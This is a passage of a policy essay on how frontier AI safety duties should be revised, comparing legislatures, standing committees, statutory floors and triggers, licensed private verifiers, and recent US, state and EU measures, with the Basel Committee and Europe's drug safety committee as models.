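Whoever has the power to revise a threshold needs to know what the threshold is for. To cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient, but to cover only the few most advanced developers, it has to rise as their training runs grow, as when American officials kept raising the export limit on supercomputers. An instruction to "keep the threshold up to date" is consistent with both aims, so a committee given that instruction would have to make a political choice that the legislature had avoided.

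### How often to revise

A toy model helps to show what is at stake in choosing a revision cycle. It is purely an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the works above. Suppose each revision makes a duty fit the technology perfectly. The misfit then grows steadily, so that after *t* years it costs society *at* a year, where *a* is the speed at which the duty goes out of date. Each revision costs *K* in staff time, consultation and disruption. If a revision happens every *T* years, the average yearly cost is

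> K/T + aT/2

The first term spreads the cost of a revision over the cycle. The second is the average misfit, which climbs from zero to *aT* and so averages half of that. Frequent revision raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when −K/T² + a/2 = 0, which gives

> T = √(2K/a)

With *K* = 2 and *a* = 1, the best interval is two years, and the yearly cost is 2. Faster technology shortens the interval, but less than proportionally because of the square root. If the duty went out of date four times as fast, the best interval would halve, from two years to one.

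Now suppose that each revision also gives industry a chance to weaken the duty, with an expected loss of 6. The total loss per revision is then 8, and the best interval between revisions doubles to four years. A legislature has to find time in its calendar, assemble a majority and learn the subject again, so suppose its loss per revision is 18.

| Who revises | Cost of each revision | Expected loss from weakening | Best interval | Yearly cost |
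|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, no industry influence | 2 | 0 | 2 years | 2 |
| Committee under industry pressure | 2 | 6 | 4 years | 4 |
| Legislature, no industry influence | 18 | 0 | 6 years | 6 |

On these numbers, the pressured committee still does better than the legislature, provided that it costs less than 2 a year to run. The comparison overstates how well the legislature would do, because it leaves out the lobbying of legislators by companies, and it also overstates how well the committee would do, because it assumes that the committee never misses a review.

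In the model's terms, people who stress speed believe that *a* is large, and people who stress capture believe that the expected loss is large. Fear of capture is a reason to revise more slowly, but the expected loss must be very large to justify hardly revising at all. For a ten-year interval to be best, the committee would have to expect a loss of 48 at each revision, 24 times what the revision itself costs. Someone who thinks companies will gut the duties whenever a committee reopens them might accept that figure, but someone who expects a few bad compromises should prefer a committee that meets less often.

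The model omits several considerations, which don't all favour the same side. It counts the loss from weakening a duty only once, but the duty may stay weak and the next revision may weaken it further. That would strengthen the case for a fixed rule. The model also averages losses over time, which makes little sense for irreversible harm.

Technology moves in jumps, which reviews on a fixed schedule can miss. If a committee on a two-year cycle had held a review in January 2024, it would have met next in January 2026, 16 months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A committee that had to meet whenever a new model made an unusual leap on certain tests could have acted in the autumn of 2024, and it could have skipped reviews in quiet years. Aviation has used triggers of this kind for decades. After a serious crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates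 and recommends rule changes to the separate agency that writes the rules.

But triggers only work if someone notices the event, and AI developers see most of the relevant evidence first. Triggers also often miss slow changes, such as a gradual fall in the cost of using a dangerous capability. A fixed deadline for review, which triggers could bring forward, would address most of these problems.

### A stability board for AI

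The measures described so far could be adopted within one country, but frontier developers sell their models worldwide, and a government that tightens their duties on its own may worry about driving them elsewhere. Several proposals would therefore create an international body, usually patterned on the Financial Stability Board.

The G20 governments set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the organisations that write international financial standards. It monitors risks to the financial system, coordinates the standards and reviews whether members carry them out, but its decisions are not legally binding. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly name the developers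 that need the closest supervision, instead of relying on a compute threshold that goes out of date.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" on this pattern in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). The idea reached heads of government in 2026. According to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a forum where countries would set AI standards together. Lehane said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. In July, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent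 testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role.

In September, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. A week later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). That goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't inspect banks or approve their products. Such a board would need technical staff, access to unreleased systems, and a government willing to stop a release when the results were bad.

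On the day of Solomon's announcement, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement on frontier AI, calling for mandatory testing before release and asking United Nations members to consider a new international body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Convening states at a threshold is the kind of event trigger that the toy model leaves out.

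Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026). The absence of these six countries is a serious weakness, because all six belong to the Financial Stability Board and most of the companies that an AI board would need to examine are American or Chinese. The signatories could still make testing a condition of selling in their markets, but companies might then release their models elsewhere first.

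Support has grown outside governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back Canada's board. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

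### Will companies invest if the duties keep changing?

A company that expects new duties in two years has a reason to delay spending on current ones. Suppose a testing system costs $20 million and would last five years, or $4 million a year. If a committee makes it useless after two years, it will have cost $10 million a year. The company may instead buy the cheapest system that passes the current test, which is the opposite of what the committee wants. Reuel and Undheim count regulatory uncertainty among the risks of the adaptive approach they favour.

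Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume that frontier developers can handle such uncertainty. That is reasonable for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, since an extra $6 million a year is a minor expense for them. But it could ruin a small developer that the law covers only because a committee has lowered the threshold.

Much of the spending also remains useful when the tests change. A developer that has hired good evaluators, built secure computers for them and learned to record incidents can use all of this for next year's test, and wastes only what it spent on things specific to the old one.

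The European Union's exhaust limits for cars suggest that companies can adapt to regularly tightened rules if they have enough notice. Between 1992 and 2014 the EU introduced six successive sets of limits for new cars. Manufacturers knew each set years ahead and developed engines and filters to meet it, although Volkswagen and others cheated on the tests. Legislators set those limits, so the example supports scheduled revision more than it supports committees. The notice periods were also far longer than frontier AI is likely to allow.

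If the committee tightens the duties every time a company shows that it can do better, it gives companies a reason to hide improvements. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factories, for example, held back output because a good year brought a higher target. An AI developer might likewise keep quiet about a promising new safeguard, but both Schuett and colleagues' sequence and experimentalist governance depend on companies revealing what works. A committee can reduce the temptation by rewarding the inventor while its rivals catch up, for instance with a longer period before its next full inspection.

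A fixed statute doesn't guarantee stable conditions either. When the law doesn't cover a new danger, governments tend to improvise, as the United States did with its order on Fable 5. A company can plan for a review with a published date and a transition period much more easily than for such an order.

The objection is strongest for investments that take years to complete and are hard to alter, such as data centres secure enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights. A committee could reasonably revise its capability tests every six months while keeping its building requirements fixed for five years.

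## The case for a mix, and how current AI laws and bills divide the work

Some parts of a safety regime go out of date faster than others. A test for dangerous capabilities may be outdated after a few months, while the size of a fine can stand for ten years. Supporters of a mix want the legislature to write the durable parts into statute and a standing body to revise the rest. In most versions, the statute says which companies are covered and sets a minimum duty and the penalties. The body decides the technical content, such as which tests developers must run.

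A testing duty on this pattern might read:

> Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall test it for loss of control and for assistance with biological weapons and cyberattacks, using the tests the Committee currently prescribes. The Committee may add risks to this list but may not remove any. A developer that releases a covered model that has not passed the tests shall pay up to $1 million a day.

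The list of risks is a *statutory floor*, a minimum duty that a standing body may raise but not lower. The Committee could not remove biological weapons from the list, but it could still prescribe an easy test for them, because the floor doesn't cover how strict the tests must be.

The toy model of revision cycles gives a rough idea of how much a floor might help. In that model, the committee under industry pressure did best to revise every four years, with a total yearly loss of 4. Suppose a floor cuts its expected loss at each revision from 6 to 1. The total loss per revision then falls from 8 to 3. With a smaller loss each time, the committee does best to revise more often, every √6 years (about two and a half), and the total yearly loss falls to about 2.4. The calculation assumes that the legislature put the floor in the right place, since the committee cannot move one that turns out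 to be useless or harmful.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year and publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

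The statute lists the topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but does not set the thresholds itself. A company can therefore update or weaken its own safety duties within days, provided that it publishes a justification.

By contrast, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. An ordinary Californian bill takes effect in the January after it passes, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would not normally change the law until January 2028.

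New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three and finds the main differences in deadlines, penalties and supervision. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York comes closest of the three states to having a standing body, because it lets officials make rules to carry out its law and has placed a new AI office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires large developers to have independent audits but has no system for licensing the auditors.

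### The European Union's division of labour

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole Union. The European Commission can raise or lower the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, through a delegated act. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, so it can cover an efficient but dangerous model without changing the rule for everyone.

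The duties are short, general standards. A developer must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies most of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it obeys the Act.

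The Commission's AI Office oversees the Code and is due to review it at least every two years. Two other bodies contribute to its work. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission may then investigate the model or designate it as having systemic risk. In the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, the companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it.

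Neither body can change a duty. The Panel comes closest to the deliberative committee that supporters of standing bodies want, but it can only warn the people who hold the power. The Panel has existed for only six months, and its usefulness depends on whether the AI Office heeds its warnings.

### The FRONTIER Act

Proposals in Congress have moved from California's model towards a stronger standing authority. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have had a federal official recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2028. In July the two introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents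 the bill as part of the same wider package.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official has 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, covering the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and the kinds of change to a model or framework that bring new duties. The framework rules must address nine topics listed in the bill, and the Under Secretary must review them at least once a year. Large developers have a year from enactment to publish their first frameworks.

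Duties increase with the size of the developer. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at release. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also retain an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a licensed private body that checks its safety practices.

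The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them, and must decide at least every two years whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Allowing only increases makes sense for the revenue and spending thresholds, because inflation gradually pushes smaller companies over a fixed line. It is odd for the compute threshold, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take efficiency gains into account. As training becomes more efficient, covering models of the same capability requires a lower threshold, which only Congress could set. If efficiency triples annually, the threshold would have to fall to about a ninth of its original level after two years.

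The restriction is defensible because lowering the threshold would bring in companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and legislators may want to make that choice themselves. But they would then have to make it about as often as the technology requires, which is the task delegation was supposed to relieve them of.

Another problem is that the bill's safety test could let developers skip worthwhile safeguards. An IVO must assess whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and expected harm of $200 billion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would cut the harm to $20 billion. The safeguard is clearly worth its cost, but read literally, the definition lets the model pass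 without it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could still include the safeguard, though the bill itself would not require it. Supporters of red lines would object to weighing benefits against catastrophic risk at all, since a promising enough model could justify almost any danger.

In emergencies, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew the final order only with a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the section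 also limits improvised orders like the one against Fable 5.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### The drafts of late 2026

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors released a full discussion draft on 2 December.

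*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which would write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

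SAFE delegates the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read the draft as letting CAISI in effect ban fully automated AI research. Whether to slow AI progress is a political decision, so it is hard to maintain that the legislature would make the political decisions and CAISI would only handle technical detail.

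The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Republican support is limited. Maloy is the only Republican backing SAFE, and Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

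### A floor that only rises

The most detailed plan for a mix comes from outside Congress. In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* set out a regime for developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The statute would name five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
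- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

A regulator could add areas but not remove any. It would also review, on a fixed cycle, the minimum standards that every company's framework must meet, drawing on companies' published practices, government analysis and independent research. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle. Developers could give input but would not have a vote.

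The standards could never fall below the level of the previous cycle. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the regulator from undoing its own mistakes. Suppose it required developers to remove certain biology papers from their training data, and researchers later found a cheaper method that protected the public better. The regulator could require the new method but couldn't drop the old requirement. ARI avoids this by allowing the technical requirements to relax as safety science advances, as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink.

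That is the right thing to protect, but it is much harder to measure than a list of requirements. Anyone can see that a regulator has deleted a rule about training data. To judge whether the replacement leaves the same margin, someone has to estimate how often people will try to misuse a model and how often they will succeed. A regulator that wanted to please the industry could approve a weaker safeguard and sincerely describe the margin as unchanged. A rising floor therefore needs a statute that forbids backsliding and outsiders who can check the estimates.

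Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check companies from the start. The proposal separates two jobs that others often combine. *Compliance assurance* means checking whether a developer follows its published framework, and *adequacy assurance* means checking whether the framework meets the federal minimum. A company that promises very little and keeps its promise would pass the compliance check but fail the adequacy check. Private verifiers could eventually help with compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

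The blueprint also has a faster channel for tracking AI systems taking over AI research, the change most likely to outpace the cycle. Developers would report each quarter, and within four business days of any material change, on how much of that research they had automated. They would have to give figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work.

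If a danger still emerged before the standards were updated, named senior officials could order a developer to stop. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a limited time while the court considered the request. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order can last 45 days without the government going to court. Three days is enough time to file a petition only if the government already has the evidence, so ARI's emergency power depends on examiners having gathered it beforehand.

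The whole regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. State laws would remain in force, so a deadlock in Congress would do less damage than it could under most sunset clauses. A company could satisfy a state requirement by obeying a federal one only if the federal requirement covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well.

Set side by side, the instruments differ most in what can change without a new statute.

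| Instrument | Fixed by the legislature | Open to revision, and by whom | How often | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Compute threshold, framework topics, penalties | Framework content, by each company | At least yearly | Either |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with higher penalties | Framework content, by each company; implementing rules, by state officials | Frameworks at least yearly | Either |
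| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar, plus independent audits | Framework content, by each company | At least yearly | Either |
| EU AI Act | General duties, maximum fines | Compute threshold, by the Commission | When necessary | Either |
| EU Code of Practice | The duties in the Act that it explains | Detailed measures, under the AI Office | At least every two years | Either |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026): frameworks | Nine topics, penalties | Minimum requirements, by the Under Secretary | At least yearly | Either |
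| FRONTIER Act (July 2026): coverage | Starting thresholds | Thresholds, by the Under Secretary | At least every two years | Upwards, covering fewer models |
| ARI blueprint | Five risk areas, penalties, nine-year sunset | Minimum standards, by the regulator | Fixed cycle | Upwards, giving more protection |

### Triggers written into statute

A legislature can also enact a *statutory trigger*, which specifies in advance what must happen when a certain event occurs, so that nobody has to find the political will at the time. The capital thresholds in American banking law work this way. AI laws already contain several triggers. A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and an incident starts the reporting period in all three American states.

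Most of these triggers only require a document. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then order a halt but doesn't have to, so a developer can learn little from the statute about whether the government would actually stop a model worth $10 billion.

ARI proposes a stronger trigger. Each company would have to state in its framework the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they agreed. Delay would then cost the developer money, whereas under most other arrangements the developer can carry on as before during a long dispute. But an examiner with a weak objection could hold up a safe product for months, so the trigger would need a deadline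 for settling disputes and someone outside the agency to enforce it.

A trigger could also keep the standing body on schedule. A statute might, for example, require individual approval for every new release if a committee has not renewed its tests within 12 months. Companies would strongly want to avoid this, so they would press the committee to finish on time. This is a penalty default like the one Sabel and Zeitlin describe, except that it targets late officials instead of secretive companies.

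### Private regulators under licence

The standing body could let others write the tests. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose and pay a regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the required outcomes. Dean Ball's plan for certified private bodies is similar, but developers could decline to take part.

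The July FRONTIER Act would make private verification compulsory for the largest developers. An applicant for an IVO licence must submit a plan that lists its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Competing private firms would thus do much of the technical revision, and the government would decide which firms were good enough.

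An opinion article in the Washington Examiner defends this arrangement, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and somebody has to build the science quickly. Several firms trying different methods might well find a good one sooner than a single agency would, and they would also produce the comparisons that experimentalist governance relies on. But a government that can't design a good test may struggle to recognise one in a licence application.

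Letting developers choose the verifier is a problem because they have an incentive to pick a lenient one, and the market will be tiny. Suppose five companies are large enough to need an IVO and three firms compete for them. At least one firm will then have no more than one client, and losing that client over a harsh report could put it out of business. ARI wants to cap the share of an IVO's revenue that comes from any single developer, but even a firm that served all five would get at least 20 per cent of its revenue from its largest client.

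ARI's other safeguards do more. Developers' fees would go through a fund that the regulator administers. Verifiers would rotate, and there would be limits on staff moving between verifiers and the companies they examine. Private firms would take on work in three phases, and only once the regulator had certified that enough qualified firms existed:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. The government examines each developer in each risk area, alongside an IVO that the developer selects.
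3. Two IVOs examine each developer in each risk area. The developer selects one and the government assigns the other.

With five developers and five risk areas, the third phase would produce 50 examinations, and the government would assign half of them. A verifier that displeased a client could therefore still get work. Any marked difference between two examinations of the same company would also prompt a review, so a lenient verifier would risk being exposed by a stricter one. The government would conduct some examinations itself in every phase, mainly so that its staff would know enough to judge the others.

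The July FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to check that an IVO is independent of the AI industry, and calls for Congress's audit office to report on the market every year. The Act has no comparable transition. ARI says no healthy market for these services exists today and that one is not certain to emerge. Demand may come first, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

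### Slow statutes and weak bodies

A mix can just as easily pair a definition that nobody updates with a body that has little power as achieve its aim of combining a statute's firmness with a committee's ability to learn. The compute thresholds in SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act both have this problem to some extent, because the officials who must review them can't lower them when efficient new models fall outside the law.

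Delegation can also hide the fact that nobody knows how to do what the statute requires. Reviewing OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods "that do not yet exist". It said the blueprint read like a list of obligations but was really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. If a legislature orders a regulator to prescribe adequate tests within 180 days and researchers haven't invented them by then, the regulator will have to miss the deadline or prescribe inadequate tests. It has an incentive to prescribe inadequate tests, because that would look better in its annual report than a missed deadline.

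Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year on its capabilities index, a pace that would add 21 points in that time. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so during the delay the government could stop a model but would have few of the standards that might help it decide when to do so.

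A weak federal mix does the most damage when it displaces something stronger. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety then on offer, but still thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would use up the political will to regulate.

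Supporters of a modest first law can reply that a small agency may grow, and that it would at least begin hiring staff and collecting evidence. Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity early depends on that hope. Their case is more plausible when the law leaves states free to go further, because a state legislature such as California's or New York's can then act if the federal agency stagnates. Developers may then have to satisfy several regulators at once, which for companies of this size mostly means paying more lawyers.

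## How the Basel Committee and Europe's drug safety committee work

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the US Commerce Department would revise general requirements and, in an emergency, halt individual models. The Basel Committee revises general standards but doesn't rule on individual banks. PRAC, Europe's drug safety committee, examines one medicine or a group of similar ones at a time and recommends what the makers should change.

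### Who sits on the Basel Committee

Under its *Charter*, the members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) are central banks and authorities that directly supervise banks. Banks and their customers have no seats. KNF's *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial supervisor, lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, plus eight observers. Some countries have several seats because they divide supervision among several agencies; the United States has four. When the Committee considers new members, it looks at how much their banking sectors matter to international stability.

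The Committee usually meets three times a year. Each member sends a senior official, such as a deputy governor or a head of supervision, who should have the authority to commit their institution. Most of the work happens between meetings, in permanent groups of senior staff, working groups of technical experts and temporary task forces. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel provides a secretariat, whose professional staff are mostly on temporary loan from the members. The people who draft a standard therefore often go back to the agencies that will apply it. They know what a supervisor can check, but they may also keep their home agency's interests in mind.

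The Basel Committee's members decide by consensus, and its charter contains no voting procedure for when they disagree. If one member objects, the others can't outvote it, so they have to bargain until it stops objecting or drop the proposal.

The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision oversees the Committee. It endorses major decisions, sets the general direction of the work, approves changes to the charter and appoints the Committee's chair from among its own members for a three-year term, renewable once. Its members run the institutions whose officials sit on the Committee, so the oversight comes from those officials' superiors rather than from an outside body. The charter gives no role to parliaments or courts.

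### What a Basel standard does

The Committee's best-known standards set the minimum capital that banks need. A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. For a loan, the basic calculation is

> required capital = size of the loan × risk weight × 8 per cent

The *risk weight* is a percentage that reflects how risky the loan is. A typical loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100 per cent. If the bank lends 100, it needs 100 × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital and can borrow the other 92. (Banks also have to hold several buffers on top of this minimum, which the example leaves out.)

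With its supervisor's approval, a bank can set its risk weights using an *internal model*, its own statistical model. If the model cuts the weight on a loan of 100 from 100 per cent to 40 per cent, the bank needs only 100 × 40% × 8% = 3.2 of capital instead of 8, and can borrow the other 96.8. If the company that took the loan then fails and the bank recovers 95, the loss of 5 wipes out the 3.2 and uses up another 1.8 of capital that the bank was holding against other loans. A bank using the 100 per cent weight would still have 3 of its 8 left. In good years, though, the bank using the 40 per cent weight does better, because 8 of capital supports 250 of lending instead of 100.

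For a loan to a company, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and the Committee's formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. The figures below are for a large company's loan with two and a half years to run, assuming that the bank would lose 45 per cent of what it is owed if the company defaulted.

| Estimated chance of default in a year | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 |
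|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 0.17% | 40% | 3.2 |
| 0.50% | 70% | 5.6 |
| 1.30% | 101% | 8.1 |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 17 to 10 defaults per 10,000 borrowers reduces the capital it must hold against those loans by about a quarter. Supervisors can struggle to tell which estimate is right, because a bank with 1,000 such borrowers would expect fewer than two defaults a year under either one.

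In 2017 the Committee agreed on a floor for banks that use internal models. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would produce. A bank that held only loans like the one in the example would have to count them at 72.5 per cent instead of 40, and the capital it needs for each loan of 100 would rise from 3.2 to 5.8. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so it might not affect a bank that also holds more heavily weighted assets.

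### From a draft to national law

Suppose the Committee wants to raise the standard weight on unrated company loans from 100 to 120 per cent, which would raise the capital required for a loan of 100 from 8 to 9.6. A working group drafts the change, and the Committee publishes the draft for comment. The Committee must consult the public on every standard, normally for 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment. It generally publishes the replies, unless the sender asks for confidentiality. Anyone can therefore read most of what the banks asked for in writing, but not what they told their supervisors in private.

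The Committee can also run a *quantitative impact study*, in which banks apply the draft to their actual loans. National supervisors send out a spreadsheet, check the answers and pass them to the secretariat, which combines them. A bank with €1 billion of unrated company loans would report a rise in its capital requirement on them from €80 million to €96 million. One such study, in 2002 and 2003, covered more than 350 banks in over 40 countries.

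These studies can reveal mistakes that nobody would find by reading the draft, such as a formula that gives two similar banks very different requirements. But the banks do the calculations, knowing that the results may influence the final standard. The studies also measure a rule's cost in capital much more directly than the number of bank failures it would prevent.

Basel standards are *soft law*, which means they have no legal force until a state adopts them. This is so even after the members have agreed on a final text and, for major decisions, the governors have endorsed it. Members promise to adopt the standards by an agreed date through their own law-making procedures. In the European Union, the Commission usually proposes legislation, which the Parliament and the member governments then amend and pass. In the United States, the banking agencies write rules under powers that Congress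 has delegated to them.

The standards are minimums, so a country may adopt stricter rules. Under the charter, a country that can't avoid departing from the text should aim for "the greatest possible equivalence" in the standard and its outcome. Whether a departure was unavoidable is open to dispute.

Peer review is the Committee's main way of holding members to their promises, and the charter commits every member to undergo it. Under a programme that began in 2012, a team of experts from other countries compares a member's rules with the Basel text and estimates how much the differences affect its banks' capital ratios. The team gives one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and the Committee publishes the report. A bad grade is embarrassing and may make foreign supervisors more suspicious of the country's banks. If a member refuses to change its law, the Committee can't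 fine the member or change the law.

### Who sits on PRAC

PRAC has a firmer legal basis than the Basel Committee. European Union Regulation No 1235/2010 made it a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A companion law, Directive 2010/84, set out how national authorities monitor medicines and jointly handle urgent safety problems.

Each of the 27 member states appoints one member and an alternate. The European Commission appoints six independent scientific experts, in fields such as clinical pharmacology and pharmacoepidemiology (the study of how medicines affect large populations). It also appoints one member to represent patients and one to represent health professionals. The member states hold 27 of the 35 votes.

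PRAC meets every month, usually for four days. It tries to reach consensus, but unlike the Basel Committee it can decide by majority and record the minority's views. For each case it appoints a *rapporteur*, a member who leads the assessment and drafts the report, usually with help from colleagues at a national medicines agency.

A different committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), evaluates applications to sell new medicines throughout the Union and recommends whether to approve them. The Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation. Keeping the committees apart should help because people who recommended a medicine may be reluctant to conclude that they missed something.

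The separation is only partial. CHMP has to rely on PRAC's scientific assessments of safety, but it remains responsible for EMA's formal opinion. In a safety review, it may depart from PRAC's recommendation if it explains its scientific reasons. The same national agencies supply most members of both committees, and the two rapporteurs for a medicine work closely together. Their cooperation is sensible because the CHMP rapporteur already knows the medicine well, but it brings back some of the pressure the separation was meant to remove.

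### How a suspicion becomes a warning

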